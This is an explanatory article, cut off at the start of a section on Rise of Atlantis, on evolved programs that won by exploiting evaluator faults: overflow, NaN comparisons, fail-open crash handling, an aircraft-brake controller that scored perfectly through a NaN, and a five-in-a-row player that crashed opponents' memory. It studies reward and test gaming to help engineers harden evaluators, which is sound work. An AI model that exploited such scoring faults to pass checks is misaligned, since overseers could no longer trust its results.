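# Evolved solutions that scored by overflow, division errors and crashes

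## How evolutionary search scores candidates, and how the scoring can break

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that work on a population of candidate solutions, such as control programs for a machine, players of a board game, mathematical formulas or pieces of software. The program repeatedly scores every candidate, drops the weaker ones and refills the population with altered copies of the stronger ones. Engineers use it when they can measure how good a solution is but do not know how to construct a good one.

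A candidate can reach the top of the ranking without doing the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolved controller for aircraft brakes that scored perfectly because the braking force was too large for the computer to store and came out as zero. The fault in such a case lies in the evaluator, meaning everything that produces the score: the simulator, any opponents, the test files, the checker and the scoring code. The evaluator measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what the experimenter wants. An exploit is a candidate that scores well through a fault in the evaluator instead of by doing the task.

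Some absurd winners are not exploits in this sense, because the evaluator worked as intended. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system that met every formal specification and beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The experimenters had not thought to rule out such a lens.

A proxy may track the goal well over ordinary candidates but stop tracking it at extreme values, a pattern called extremal divergence, or extremal Goodhart. Strong search selects for extreme values, so exploits raise the question of whether it also selects for candidates whose proxy scores no longer track the goal.

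### One generation

Each generation consists of evaluation, selection and variation. Suppose the population is 100 controllers for a simulated walking robot, scored by how far the robot travels before it falls. To evaluate them, the program runs each controller in the simulator, and a rule called the fitness function turns each run into a single score, such as 3.1 metres.

The program then ranks the hundred scores and picks parents. In a simple scheme, the 50 highest scorers leave two offspring each and the other 50 leave none. Other schemes draw parents at random, giving higher scorers better odds. Many also copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that it isn't lost.

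Last, the program creates variation by changing a few values in each copy at random (mutation) or splicing together parts of two parents (crossover). In some recent systems, a language model writes the altered copies. The hundred new candidates go back into the simulator, and the loop runs for tens or thousands of generations. Some experiments score by penalty, so lower is better and zero is usually the best possible score.

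The simulator computes many details of each run, such as where the robot put its feet, how fast each joint turned, and whether a leg passed through the floor. The fitness function reduces the run to one number, and selection uses only that number. A controller that walked 3.1 metres and one that scored 3.1 because of a bug are equally likely to leave offspring. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole in the measure is often easier to reach than the intended behaviour, which gives solutions that exploit bugs an advantage.

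Selection also multiplies whatever it picks. Suppose one of the hundred controllers triggers a bug that gives it an unbeatable score, and its offspring inherit the behavior. Under the simple scheme, its line doubles each generation, reaching 64 controllers after six generations and filling the population after seven. The bug may be so rare that a random controller would almost never trigger it, but it only has to happen once, and a run of 500 generations gives this population 50,000 chances. Experimenters don't watch all 50,000 robots, though one who watched the winner might see the problem in seconds.

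### Arithmetic at the ends of its range

Evolutionary search calculates scores with computer arithmetic, which matches ordinary arithmetic only over a limited range. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits (bits), commonly 32 or 64, and programming languages differ in how they handle results that don't fit.

Computer integers can wrap around when a result is too large to store. A signed 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. In Java, adding 1 to the highest value gives the lowest, with no sign of an error, according to the coding rules of the SEI, a software-engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University. A large result can also be stored as exactly zero. MITRE's *CWE-190*, an entry in a public catalogue of software faults, has an example from the remote-login program OpenSSH. Multiplying 1,073,741,824 by 4 gives 4,294,967,296, which is one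 more than 32 bits can represent, so the stored answer is 0.

Numbers with a fractional part use a different format, floating point, which stores a limited number of digits and an exponent. Its range is far wider, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits, and it does not wrap. A result that exceeds the largest value becomes a special value, infinity. In 32 bits, for example, 10³⁰ × 10³⁰ gives infinity instead of 10⁶⁰.

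In later calculations, infinity counts as larger than every finite number, so in an experiment that rewards high scores, a candidate with an infinite score always beats one with a finite score. Any finite number divided by infinity is zero. If a simulator calculates stopping time as speed divided by deceleration, and the deceleration has overflowed to infinity, the stopping time comes out as zero.

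Some operations, such as infinity minus infinity, zero divided by zero and the square root of −1, have no sensible answer even by these rules, and they produce NaN, short for "not a number". GNU's *Infinity and NaN*, a page in the manual of a widely used C programming library, describes two properties of NaN that matter for scoring. First, almost any calculation that includes NaN yields NaN, so a single undefined step inside a simulator can turn the final score into NaN. Second, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any number, and it is not equal to itself.

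Because a less-than comparison with NaN is always false, a ranking can depend on the order in which candidates are compared. Many programs find the lowest penalty by storing the best one so far and replacing it whenever a new penalty is smaller. If a NaN arrives midway, the program skips it. If the NaN comes first and the program uses it as the starting value, no later penalty can replace it, and the broken candidate is ranked best.

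Dividing an integer by zero normally stops the program with an error. With floating-point numbers, division by zero returns infinity by default and the program carries on, as *Special Floating-Point Values and Performance*, a set of course notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, explains. If a fitness function rewards distance travelled per unit of energy, a robot that uses no energy scores infinity (1/0) if it slides one metre and NaN (0/0) if it never moves. Dividing by a number close to zero produces no special value. For example, 1 ÷ 10⁻³⁰ is 10³⁰, an enormous score that the software treats like any other number.

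Underflow, the opposite of overflow, happens when a number is too close to zero to be represented accurately. In 32 bits, numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ begin to lose digits, and those below about 10⁻⁴⁵ become zero. The product 10⁻²⁵ × 10⁻²⁵ should be 10⁻⁵⁰ but comes out as 0. The error is negligible on its own, but a later step may magnify it. For example, 10⁻⁴⁹ divided by 10⁻⁵⁰ should be 10, but in 32 bits both numbers have already become zero, and dividing zero by zero gives NaN.

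### A penalty that fails to apply

Many fitness functions include a line such as "if force is greater than limit, add penalty" to deter dangerous candidates, and it works over the ordinary range of forces. Suppose a simulator models the braking of a 50,000-kilogram vehicle. It calculates force as mass times deceleration and stores the result as a whole number of millinewtons (thousandths of a newton) in a signed 32-bit integer, with a limit of one billion. The last two rows of the table show the same test in a floating-point version of the simulator.

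| What happens in the simulation | True force (millinewtons) | Stored value | Is force greater than limit? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration of 16 m/s² | 800,000,000 | 800,000,000 | No | None |
| Deceleration of 40 m/s² | 2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | Yes | Added |
| Deceleration of 60 m/s² | 3,000,000,000 | −1,294,967,296 | No | None |
| Deceleration of 100 m/s² | 5,000,000,000 | 705,032,704 | No | None |
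| Force overflows in floating point | Too large to store | Infinity | Yes | Added |
| Infinity minus infinity in floating point | Undefined | NaN | No | None |

The program adds a penalty when the stored force is greater than the limit. A controller that brakes too hard receives a penalty, but one that brakes even harder, at 60 m/s², avoids it because the force is stored as a negative number. A force of NaN also avoids the penalty, because a greater-than comparison with NaN is always false. If the force is infinity, the comparison is true and the program adds the penalty.

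A wrapped result can be any of the roughly 4.29 billion values that 32 bits can represent, and only about 1.15 billion of those are above this limit. If overflowing forces are spread evenly across those values, nearly three in four pass as safe.

Software engineers are familiar with this fault in other kinds of programs. MITRE's *Numeric Range Comparison Without Minimum Check* defines it as testing a value against a maximum but not a minimum, and the catalogue lists a security hole in which an integer overflowed, became negative and passed such a check. Adding a minimum would catch the negative force in the table, but not the force for a deceleration of 100 m/s², which wraps past the negative numbers to an ordinary-looking 705,032,704. To catch that error, the program has to act before the number wraps, and the SEI gives three ways to do it: test the inputs before multiplying, do the calculation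 in a larger type, or use integers of unlimited size.

NaN needs a separate fix, which can be as simple as rewording the penalty rule. "Add the penalty unless force lies between zero and the limit" penalises NaN, because NaN does not lie between any two numbers. Guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives a more explicit fix in an example about a package's maximum weight. The corrected code rejects NaN, infinite and negative inputs before comparing the weight with the maximum.

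### How a crash becomes a score

Sometimes the evaluator produces no number because one of its programs has crashed, run out of memory or lost a file. The search still needs a score for that candidate, so some rule assigns one, even if nobody chose that rule deliberately.

In tournaments, a player that returns no move often forfeits the game. This rule is reasonable when players crash through their own mistakes, but it also lets a candidate win by making its opponent crash. An evolved five-in-a-row player in the collection by Lehman and colleagues won many games that way.

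A missing file can give a candidate a perfect score. A checker may start its error count at zero and add one for each difference between the candidate's output and a file of correct answers. If that file is gone, the checker finds no differences and the count stays at zero. Survival contests can fail in a similar way. Suppose the search removes whichever player a match record lists as the loser. If the game crashes before it writes the record, both players stay in the population.

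In security engineering, MITRE's *CWE-636* uses "failing open" to describe a product that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. For example, a network switch normally sends each message only to the intended machine, but when its address table overflows, it may send messages to every machine, including an eavesdropper's. By analogy, a fail-open evaluator gives a candidate a good score, or does not eliminate it, when it cannot compute the true score. The penalty line in the previous example also fits this definition, although no program crashed there.

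MITRE traces the fault to a wish to keep the system running and save on support, and evolutionary search creates the same temptation. A run may last for days, and randomly altered candidates constantly break things, so the experimenter has the program catch each error and continue rather than let one bad candidate stop the run. This is harmless if the program also gives the failed candidate the worst possible score. A sound candidate that meets an unrelated crash is then thrown away, but losing a few usually matters little in a search that produces thousands.

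### Where the accounts come from

For decades, researchers passed on most of these stories by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues suggest that few were published because journals expect an account of the experiment that finally worked, the surprise often had nothing to do with the research question, and surprise is subjective. When a bug ruined a week of runs, researchers fixed it and didn't mention it in the paper.

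To put the stories on record, the organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes from them, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked. A preprint came out in 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020. Some of the anecdotes describe legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected, or parallels with living things. The faults described above appear under two other headings, "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging".

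First-hand accounts like these are good evidence that something happened and how it worked, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Nobody counted the runs in which no exploit appeared, and the organisers chose the stories partly for their appeal. They propose surveying practitioners to learn how common such surprises are.

The collection is also biased toward spectacular exploits, which matters for extremal divergence. An experimenter who sees a perfect score on a hard problem becomes suspicious and finds the bug. A candidate that gains five per cent from a rounding error raises no such suspicion and may be published as a modest success. Spectacular exploits would therefore dominate the collection even if faults in evaluators inflated scores just as often in the middle of the range.

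## The aircraft-brake controller that scored perfectly when a force calculation overflowed

The aircraft-brake controller comes from Robert Feldt, who studied software reliability at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and later co-authored the anecdote collection. He had already written about the project in papers between 1998 and 2002, much closer to the event than the famous version. In all the accounts, a simulator fault produced perfect scores, but they differ on which number was wrong.

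### Stopping an aircraft of unknown weight

Builders of fault-tolerant systems sometimes run several independently written programs side by side and take a majority vote, so that a mistake in one does no harm. Hiring several teams costs a lot, and programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) proposed evolving the programs instead. Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which every candidate is a computer program, in this case a tree of functions, variables and constants.

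The programs had to control an arresting system, the equipment that catches an aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks a cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and brakes on the drums stop the aircraft. An evolved program ran once for every 10 metres of cable. It received the length of cable already let out and how fast the drum was turning, and it returned the brake pressure for the next 10 metres.

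Feldt took most of the requirements from a US Air Force specification. The aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, the critical length of the tape, and as near as possible to a target distance. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) gives that target as 275 metres in a companion experiment. The force in the cable or tape could not exceed 360 kilonewtons, the pilot could not experience more than 2.8 g, and the pull on the hook had to stay below what the airframe could bear. Aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second, with at most 88.1 million joules of energy.

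The task was hard because the programs had to brake each aircraft without being given its mass. Stopping an aircraft with the maximum energy in 275 metres takes an average force of about 320 kilonewtons. The same force on a 4,000-kilogram aircraft would produce more than 8 g, nearly three times the pilot's limit. The programs had to infer the mass while braking, from how the drum slowed down.

### The penalty scheme

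During evolution, a simulator ran each program on 25 combinations of mass and speed, in time steps of 62.5 milliseconds. The fitness function added up penalties for stopping distance, cable force, deceleration and hook force across all 25 landings. Feldt notes that a perfect program would score zero.

For stopping distance, a program received a basic penalty of 80 per cent of the maximum if the aircraft ran past 335 metres. It also received a guiding penalty of up to the other 20 per cent if the aircraft was still moving at that point. If the maximum is 1,000 units, a program that never braked would receive close to 1,000, and one that very nearly stopped the aircraft would receive little more than 800. Without the guiding penalty, both would receive 800, and selection could not favour the better one. The other three criteria worked similarly.

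Half of the experimental settings also included a much smaller penalty for an aircraft that stopped in the wrong place. This penalty was 30 units at the start, fell linearly to zero at the target distance and rose linearly to 30 again at 335 metres.

The program therefore incurred heavy penalties only if the stopping position was greater than 335 metres, the speed there was greater than zero, or a force was greater than its limit. The published rules contain no penalty for an implausibly low force, so an aircraft that came to rest with no force on it at all would break none of them.

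### Two accounts of the fault

In Lehman and colleagues' version, Feldt began the work in 1997 and expected evolution to need many generations. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for simulated heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and turned to the physics simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. If the force was too large to store, the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes treated it as zero. The simulator then registered no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so a controller that would have wrecked a real aircraft got a perfect score.

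Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, describes the episode twice and attributes it to a NaN value rather than an overflow. The simulator did not properly handle exceptional values from the controllers. A program that returned NaN in one particular state of the simulation could make the simulator register an unrealistic success that used no energy. The exploit worked so well that the whole population soon used it. Feldt found the fault easily after tracing a simulated braking by one of the programs, then repaired it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

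The enormous force appears only in the 2018 account, which doesn't mention the NaN described in 2002. The 2002 account deserves more weight on the mechanism because Feldt wrote it alone, about five years after the event rather than twenty-one, and identified NaN as the value that caused the problem.

Another problem with the later account is that its heading calls the fault a floating-point overflow. Floating-point numbers overflow to infinity instead of rolling over as integers do, and an infinite force would have earned the penalty.

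A force of zero doesn't by itself explain a perfect score. If the simulator had used that zero to calculate the aircraft's motion, the aircraft would have rolled past 335 metres without slowing down and received the penalty for overrunning. So the simulator either recorded one force and used another for braking, or counted something else as a stop.

### A reconstruction

Neither account includes the faulty code, so the following reconstruction is based on the published scoring rules and how Java handles numbers. Feldt ported the simulator from C to Java, but neither account specifies which version was running when the fault appeared.

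A program first has to produce NaN. In some settings of the published experiment, programs could use the sine and exponential functions and the index of the current 10-metre checkpoint, which are enough to build the four-node program sin(exp(exp(index))). At checkpoint 6, exp(exp(index)) is about 10¹⁷⁵, which fits in a 64-bit floating-point number, and its sine is an ordinary value between −1 and 1. At checkpoint 7, exp(exp(index)) overflows to infinity, and the sine of infinity is NaN. The best programs of the published runs were much larger, averaging about 100 nodes. Dividing zero by zero would also give NaN, if the system's division function allowed it.

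The simulator then takes the NaN as a brake pressure. It calculates force from pressure, deceleration from force and the new speed from deceleration, so all three become NaN. If the simulator repeats its time step only while the speed is greater than zero, a speed of NaN fails that test just as zero would, so the loop ends and the simulator treats the aircraft as stopped.

If the program applied no pressure before it returned NaN, the largest recorded force is zero, and the aircraft's position is where it was at that moment. None of the heavy penalties applies, and the penalty for stopping in a poor place is at most 30 units. A program that let the aircraft roll freely and returned NaN close to the target distance would avoid most of that penalty too. This would fit Feldt's remarks that the trick needed a specific state of the simulation and used no energy.

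Other faults could also have hidden the force. The table compares them, assuming Java's rules.

| Possible fault | Force that the scoring code receives | Matches "read as zero" (2018)? | Matches NaN (2002)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer force wraps around | Almost any value, and exactly zero only for multiples of 2³² | Rarely | No |
| Floating-point force overflows | Infinity, which exceeds every limit | No | No |
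| Infinity converted to a 32-bit integer | 2,147,483,647, the largest possible value | No | No |
| NaN compared directly with the limit | NaN, which exceeds no limit | Only in its effect | Yes |
| NaN converted to an integer | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| NaN offered to a running maximum that starts at zero | 0, or the largest earlier force | Yes | Yes |

The row on converting NaN to an integer depends on Java's language specification, which defines the result as zero. C leaves that conversion undefined, so the same line of code could behave differently before and after the port. A running maximum, which keeps the largest force so far, would skip a NaN.

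Both accounts would be true if an evolved program computed a value so large that it overflowed, a later step turned the result into NaN, and the scoring code then recorded a force of zero. The NaN step could easily have dropped out of the story over two decades. Integer wraparound, which the 2018 wording suggests, fits less well because the simulator would have to store forces as integers, and a wrapped force would rarely be exactly zero.

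### After the repair

In the results Feldt published in December 1998, programs did not appear to reach perfect scores instantly. Each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations. Feldt ran each of 16 combinations of settings five times, which took five days on a large Sun server. Feldt then tested the best program from each of the 80 runs on 10,000 landings spread evenly over the permitted masses and speeds.

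On average, these 80 programs succeeded in 87.01 per cent of the landings. The best succeeded in 96.08 per cent (392 failures) and the worst in 63.91 per cent. On 22 of the test landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed. The programs mostly decelerated light, fast aircraft too hard, probably because they made poor use of clues about mass. With heavy, fast aircraft, they tended to overload the hook or stop too late, having braked too gently at the start.

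That makes about 16 million scored programs, and no winning program handled every test landing. Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), describes the braking task in its conclusions as too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. With the faulty simulator, the same kind of search had reached a perfect score almost immediately.

The 10,000 test landings would probably not have exposed the exploit because, although they were new to the programs, they ran on the same simulator. Feldt counted a landing as a failure if the stopping distance or one of the forces exceeded its limit, and a comparison never treats NaN as greater than a limit. A program with the NaN trick could therefore have passed the final examination with 100 per cent. Feldt found the trick by becoming suspicious and tracing a single landing step by step.

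The 1998 article does not mention the episode, but one of its warnings reads like a lesson from it. Feldt calls it crucial that the evaluation environment be free of errors, because it is used to evaluate every program and is therefore "a single point of failure". Such errors are especially dangerous in a project about voting. Feldt tried all 120 teams of three that the ten best programs could form, and in 41 of them the vote failed less often than the best member did alone. One team cut its failures from 559 to 444. Voting helps only because the members fail on different landings. If all three had evolved the same trick in the same faulty simulator, they would have agreed every time and left a real aircraft without brakes.

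The published scores range from 64 to 96 per cent. This rules out a remaining fault that gave full marks on every landing to any program that found it, but a smaller fault could still have added two or three percentage points.

A later finding shows how hard such a fault is to recognise. In a 1999 paper that the thesis reprints, Feldt analysed 400 evolved controllers and found that none broke the 360-kilonewton limit on the cable. Feldt suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that the customer could save money with a weaker one. That may well be right, since the cable pulls on two drums and each side carries only part of the load. But a broken check could produce the same result, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

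### How the story changed in retelling

Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier, but all of Feldt's papers from the time that describe it place it on a runway, and they draw on a specification for an Air Force system, the portable BAK-12 friction brake. The heavy bombers are also hard to reconcile with the published limit of 25,000 kilograms, although Feldt may have used a different range of aircraft in the early runs. Neither detail affects the fault, but they show how inaccurate a first-hand memory can become in twenty years, and the description of the overflow relies on the same memory.

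The press version, by Derek Thompson in *The Atlantic* of September 2018, went much further. *A perfect score*, a web page that reproduces the passage, lists the anecdote collection and a podcast as its sources. In Thompson's telling, an algorithm had to work out how to land a virtual airplane with minimal force. It discovered that a crash would register a force too large for the program's memory, which the program would count as a perfect score. So it "crashed the plane, over and over again".

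Feldt's programs set brake pressure for an aircraft that was already on the ground. The simulator calculated positions, speeds, decelerations and forces, and Feldt describes no model of a crash or of passengers. In every version of the fault, a single number went wrong, and the program did not run out of memory. The programs scored so well because the scoring code recorded a smooth and gentle stop. The behavior recurred without any algorithm deciding to crash again, because selection copied the successful programs.

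### Searching for faults on purpose

Feldt's 1998 article left the bug out. Feldt quotes the evolutionary-computation researcher Peter Bentley, who complained that such bugs "are never reported in any publication" even though they show what evolution can do. By 2002 Feldt had come to see the bug as an unintended test of the simulator, which was an unusual response for the time. Every evolved program had to interact with the simulator, and selection favored those that raised their scores by triggering errors in it. Feldt asked whether one could deliberately use a search to test ordinary software in the same way.

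The result was WiseR, a prototype written in Ruby. It searches for test cases that make a program behave in ways its developer has not yet seen, and the developer then judges whether each behaviour is correct. The brake experiment rewarded programs for scoring well and revealed the fault as a side effect, whereas WiseR searches for odd behaviour directly by rewarding tests that differ from earlier ones.

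For a case study, Feldt took a short routine that returns the largest element of a list and planted an error that made it skip the last element. WiseR produced the list [−196424314, 837355386], for which the routine returned the negative number. WiseR also tested an empty list, which the developer in the example had forgotten to handle, and the routine raised an error. The demonstration is very small, and Feldt did not compare the method with random testing, so it does not show that evolution was necessary to find either problem.

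Lehman and colleagues credit the brake experiment with insights that led to Feldt's ideas about evolving tests, and say others later counted this work among the important early contributions to search-based software engineering. That field uses evolutionary and similar searches to solve problems in building and testing software. The field also had other origins. The survey of related work in Feldt's thesis includes a 1996 study, a year before the brake controllers exploited the bug, in which Jones, Sthamer and Eyres used a genetic algorithm to generate test data. It also covers Nigel Tracey and colleagues, who applied such a search to a real safety-critical system. Their search favored inputs that came closer to raising an exception, the kind of event that Feldt's simulator had mishandled, and found inputs that raised one.

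## The five-in-a-row player that won by exhausting its opponents' memory

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. For the final project, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a game like tic-tac-toe in which the first player to line up five stones wins, on an infinitely large board. Students could use any method, and Lehman and colleagues report that most entries were look-ahead programs, which examine possible moves and replies. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

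Miikkulainen co-authored the anecdote collection and has told the story at least twice since. In Lex Fridman's podcast episode *Risto Miikkulainen* (2021), Miikkulainen said that the evolved player won the tournament, mostly because the other teams' programs crashed. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook that Miikkulainen co-wrote, describes the trick in a single sentence. All three accounts give the same mechanism, unlike the two accounts of the brake controller. However, they probably all rely on one person's memory, and none gives the number of entries or games.

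### How SANE evolves a network

A neural network consists of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed formula called its activation function. In a game-playing network, the input units describe the board and the output units indicate a move. The network's skill depends on its weights.

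Finding good weights by correcting a network after every move requires someone to know the right move. In a board game, often the only certain information is who won. In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen avoid this problem by scoring each network on its overall performance in a game. They use Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution (SANE), a method that Moriarty developed as a doctoral student and that the group had already applied to Othello.

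SANE evolves two populations together. The first contains single neurons, each a short list of connections and their weights. The second contains blueprints, each a list of the neurons that make up one network. In every generation, the program builds each blueprint's network, has it play, and gives the blueprint the resulting score. Each neuron receives the average score of the networks that included it. The best blueprints then breed with one another, and so do the best neurons.

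For Go on a 9 × 9 board, Richards and colleagues used 4,000 neurons and 200 blueprints, with 500 neurons in each network, so each neuron took part in an average of 25 networks per generation. Averaging scores across those networks favours neurons that are useful in many combinations. But the scores depend on game results, so if the opponent crashes and the network gets the win, every neuron in that network shares the credit.

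### Naming a distant square

The group's earlier networks could not have made a far-away move. In *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1995) used an older method than SANE and gave each network 64 output units, one for every square of the Othello board. The program played the legal move with the strongest output. The Go networks also had one output per board position.

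An infinite board would need infinitely many outputs. The class entry solved this by having its output units produce coordinates, and it used an exponential activation function so that they could cover a wide range. Such a unit turns an input of *x* into *e*ˣ, so an input of 1 gives about 3, 3 gives about 20, and 9 gives about 8,100. Adding about 0.7 to any input doubles the coordinate.

This makes distant squares easy to reach. Mutating a few weights could move a stone from the middle of the game to thousands of squares away, and some random networks in the first generation may well have played such moves. If so, selection only had to favor those networks for the behavior to spread, and no rare accident was needed to produce it.

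### What the move cost the opponents

The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant stone, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. No account gives their code or the size of the computers' memory, so the figures below are only illustrative. They are for an opponent that stores the board as a square grid, with one byte per square, and extends the grid to the coordinate of the farthest stone.

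| Coordinate of the stone | Input the exponential unit needs | Squares to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.7 | 225 | 225 bytes |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 million | About 1 MB |
| 8,192 | 9.0 | 67 million | 64 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1 trillion | About 930 GB |

Many desktop computers in 1997 had less than 64 MB of memory. Some look-ahead programs copy the board for each line of play they examine, so they could need several times as much. Ten copies of a 64 MB board would take 640 MB. In the interview with Fridman, Miikkulainen said the move was something like millions of squares away. If both coordinates were that large, any opponent that stored every square would have run out of memory.

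The memory needed also depends on the direction of the move. If the stone is far away along only one axis and the program stores a rectangular board, a board of 8,192 by 15 cells takes just 120 KB. Memory grows with the square of the distance only if the stone is far away along both axes or the program always keeps its board square.

A program that stores only the stones, not the empty squares, needs about nine bytes per stone however far apart they are: four for each coordinate and one for the colour. Distance would cause a problem only if a signed 32-bit coordinate wrapped around, which takes an input of about 21.5 to the exponential unit. The evolved player's program kept running after the move, so it presumably either stored the board in a similar way or looked at only part of it.

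### An extreme move with an ordinary score

Unlike the brake controllers, the five-in-a-row player did not have a suspiciously good score, because a win by forfeit counted as much as a win with five stones in a row. The coordinates of its moves were extreme, but in a table of results it would have looked like a strong player.

Selection favoured a more distant move only if it beat more opponents. Suppose one opponent crashes when the board is 1,000 squares wide, another at 8,000 and a third at 50,000. A stone at 8,192 beats the first two, and so does a stone at 40,000. A stone past 50,000 beats all three, and moving it farther doesn't change the score.

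The case fits extremal divergence only loosely. The proxy, number of wins, could fail at a moderate value as easily as at the highest, because the moves lay outside the range the opponents could handle.

A distant opening move wastes a turn against any opponent that keeps running, so evolution would have weeded it out unless opponents were already crashing in the games that determined fitness. The accounts do not identify those opponents, which could have been other students' entries or a single training program that happened to enlarge its board in the same way as the tournament opponents did. In the second case, the trick carried over to the tournament because many programmers had chosen to enlarge the board that way.

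### Exploit or legal move?

There is a good argument that the player did nothing wrong. *Go Moku* describes the usual game, in which a player may place a stone on any empty point of a 225-point board. If the board is infinite, a point a million squares away is as legal as any other. Lehman and colleagues call the distant moves "non-existent", which is hard to reconcile with an infinite board, and the opposing programs that expanded their boards to include the stone evidently handled the move as valid. Their programmers knew that the board had no edge but assumed the game would stay small.

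Miikkulainen's textbook is close to this view. It lists the win among creative solutions, next to a simulated race car that took a longer line through the curves to keep its speed up. The anecdote collection classifies the win as "unintended debugging", along with simulated creatures that exploited errors in a physics program.

The player's strategy was an exploit if the aim was to evolve skill at five-in-a-row, but not if the aim was just to win this tournament. In the first case, the opponents and the forfeit rule were part of the evaluator, and the evaluator was fail-open because it gave the evolved player a win after a crash, when nobody could know who would have won the game.

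Ordinary play can exhaust a program's memory too. NetBSD Wiki's *gomoku(6)'s brain* says that the five-in-a-row program included with the NetBSD operating system uses a lot of memory in difficult positions and can run out on a small machine. An opponent that wins this way has at least created a difficult position, whereas the evolved player needed only one stone that was useless for making a line.

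In Othello, exploiting an opponent's weakness did produce skill. Moriarty and Miikkulainen deliberately gave their networks a look-ahead opponent that favoured good squares such as corners but took no account of mobility, the number of moves each side has available. After 2,000 generations, the best networks won 70 per cent of their games against it. They held few pieces until late in the game and left the opponent with only bad moves, a strategy that tournament players also use. The evolved network later played in the same style against an opponent that moved at random.

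A similar test, replaying the matches against opponents that store only a list of stones, would settle the five-in-a-row case, but no account mentions one. If most of the wins came from crashes, as Miikkulainen recalls, the player would probably have lost most of those matches in the replay. Its record was therefore the product of an exploit and a poor measure of skill, even though its makers broke no known rule of the tournament.

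The same opening would have lost at once under slightly different rules. Montana State University's *Program 4*, an assignment for another class tournament in five-in-a-row, fixed the board at 15 by 15 and made any illegal move a loss. The instructor also asked students not to exploit flaws in the referee program. Students can obey such a request, but it doesn't affect an evolutionary search unless someone builds it into the fitness function or the rules of the game.

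Richards and colleagues changed the rules to fix a different problem in Go. Unskilled players can prolong a game almost indefinitely by filling in their own safe territory, so the experimenters capped the number of moves and counted any overlong game as a loss for the network. Selection then worked against prolonging games. In the Austin five-in-a-row game, requiring each stone to lie within 100 squares of another would have prevented the far-away move without affecting normal play.

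### Core War, where crashing the opponent is the aim

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, crashing an opponent is a legitimate way to win. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve players for the game. Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang and David Ha, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the 2025 textbook with Miikkulainen.

The players are short programs called warriors. They share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction, and a simulator executes them in turn, one instruction at a time. Any warrior can overwrite any cell. If a warrior writes a DAT instruction where an opponent's process is about to execute, that process ends. The last warrior running wins. No move can change the size of the memory.

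Kumar and colleagues' fitness function rewards both survival and killing. A battle between *N* warriors has *N* points, spread evenly over its time steps, and the warriors alive at each step split that step's points equally. In a duel of 80,000 steps, two warriors that both survive get 1 point each. If one dies after 20,000 steps, it keeps 0.25 points and the survivor ends with 1.75. As written, the formula divides zero by zero at any step when no warrior is alive, so the scoring code must handle that case separately.

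In the first experiment, the search ran for 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written warriors, using the language model GPT-4.1 mini to make the alterations. Of the human warriors, 96.3 per cent lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent of them on average. Most had evolved to crash one specific opponent. The score was accurate and the way of winning was legitimate, but success against the training opponent was still a poor guide to general strength.

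The second experiment ran in rounds, and in the full version each new warrior had to fight all the earlier champions at once. Later champions did better against human-written warriors they had not met during evolution, and one warrior from these runs defeated 80 per cent of the human-written ones. The same remedy might have worked in Austin if at least one practice opponent could cope with a distant stone. Adding more opponents with the same flaw would only have increased the reward for the distant move.

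The crashes also differ. When a Core War warrior dies, the simulator keeps running and records the death, so the score reflects something that happened within the game. In Austin, an opponent's real software crashed, and the game stopped without a result on the board. The Core War equivalent would be a warrior that crashed the simulator. Kumar and colleagues stress that warriors cannot run outside their artificial machine, which protects the computer but does not guarantee that the simulator is free of bugs.

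## The strategy-game players that survived by crashing the game

The five-in-a-row player won because its opponents crashed, but in the strategy game Rise of Atlantis, evolved players crashed the game itself, so the match had no loser. The experimenters were looking for faults in the game, including crashes.

A team at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany developed the strategy game Rise of Atlantis partly as a research project. In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) set out to find flaws in its rules without paying for long rounds of human testing. They planned to evolve computer players, study how the successful ones won, and change any rule that made the game dull. They looked for dominant strategies, which beat the alternatives in every situation and leave a player nothing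 to decide, and for inferior choices, which never help. They also hoped to find bugs.

### The game and its players

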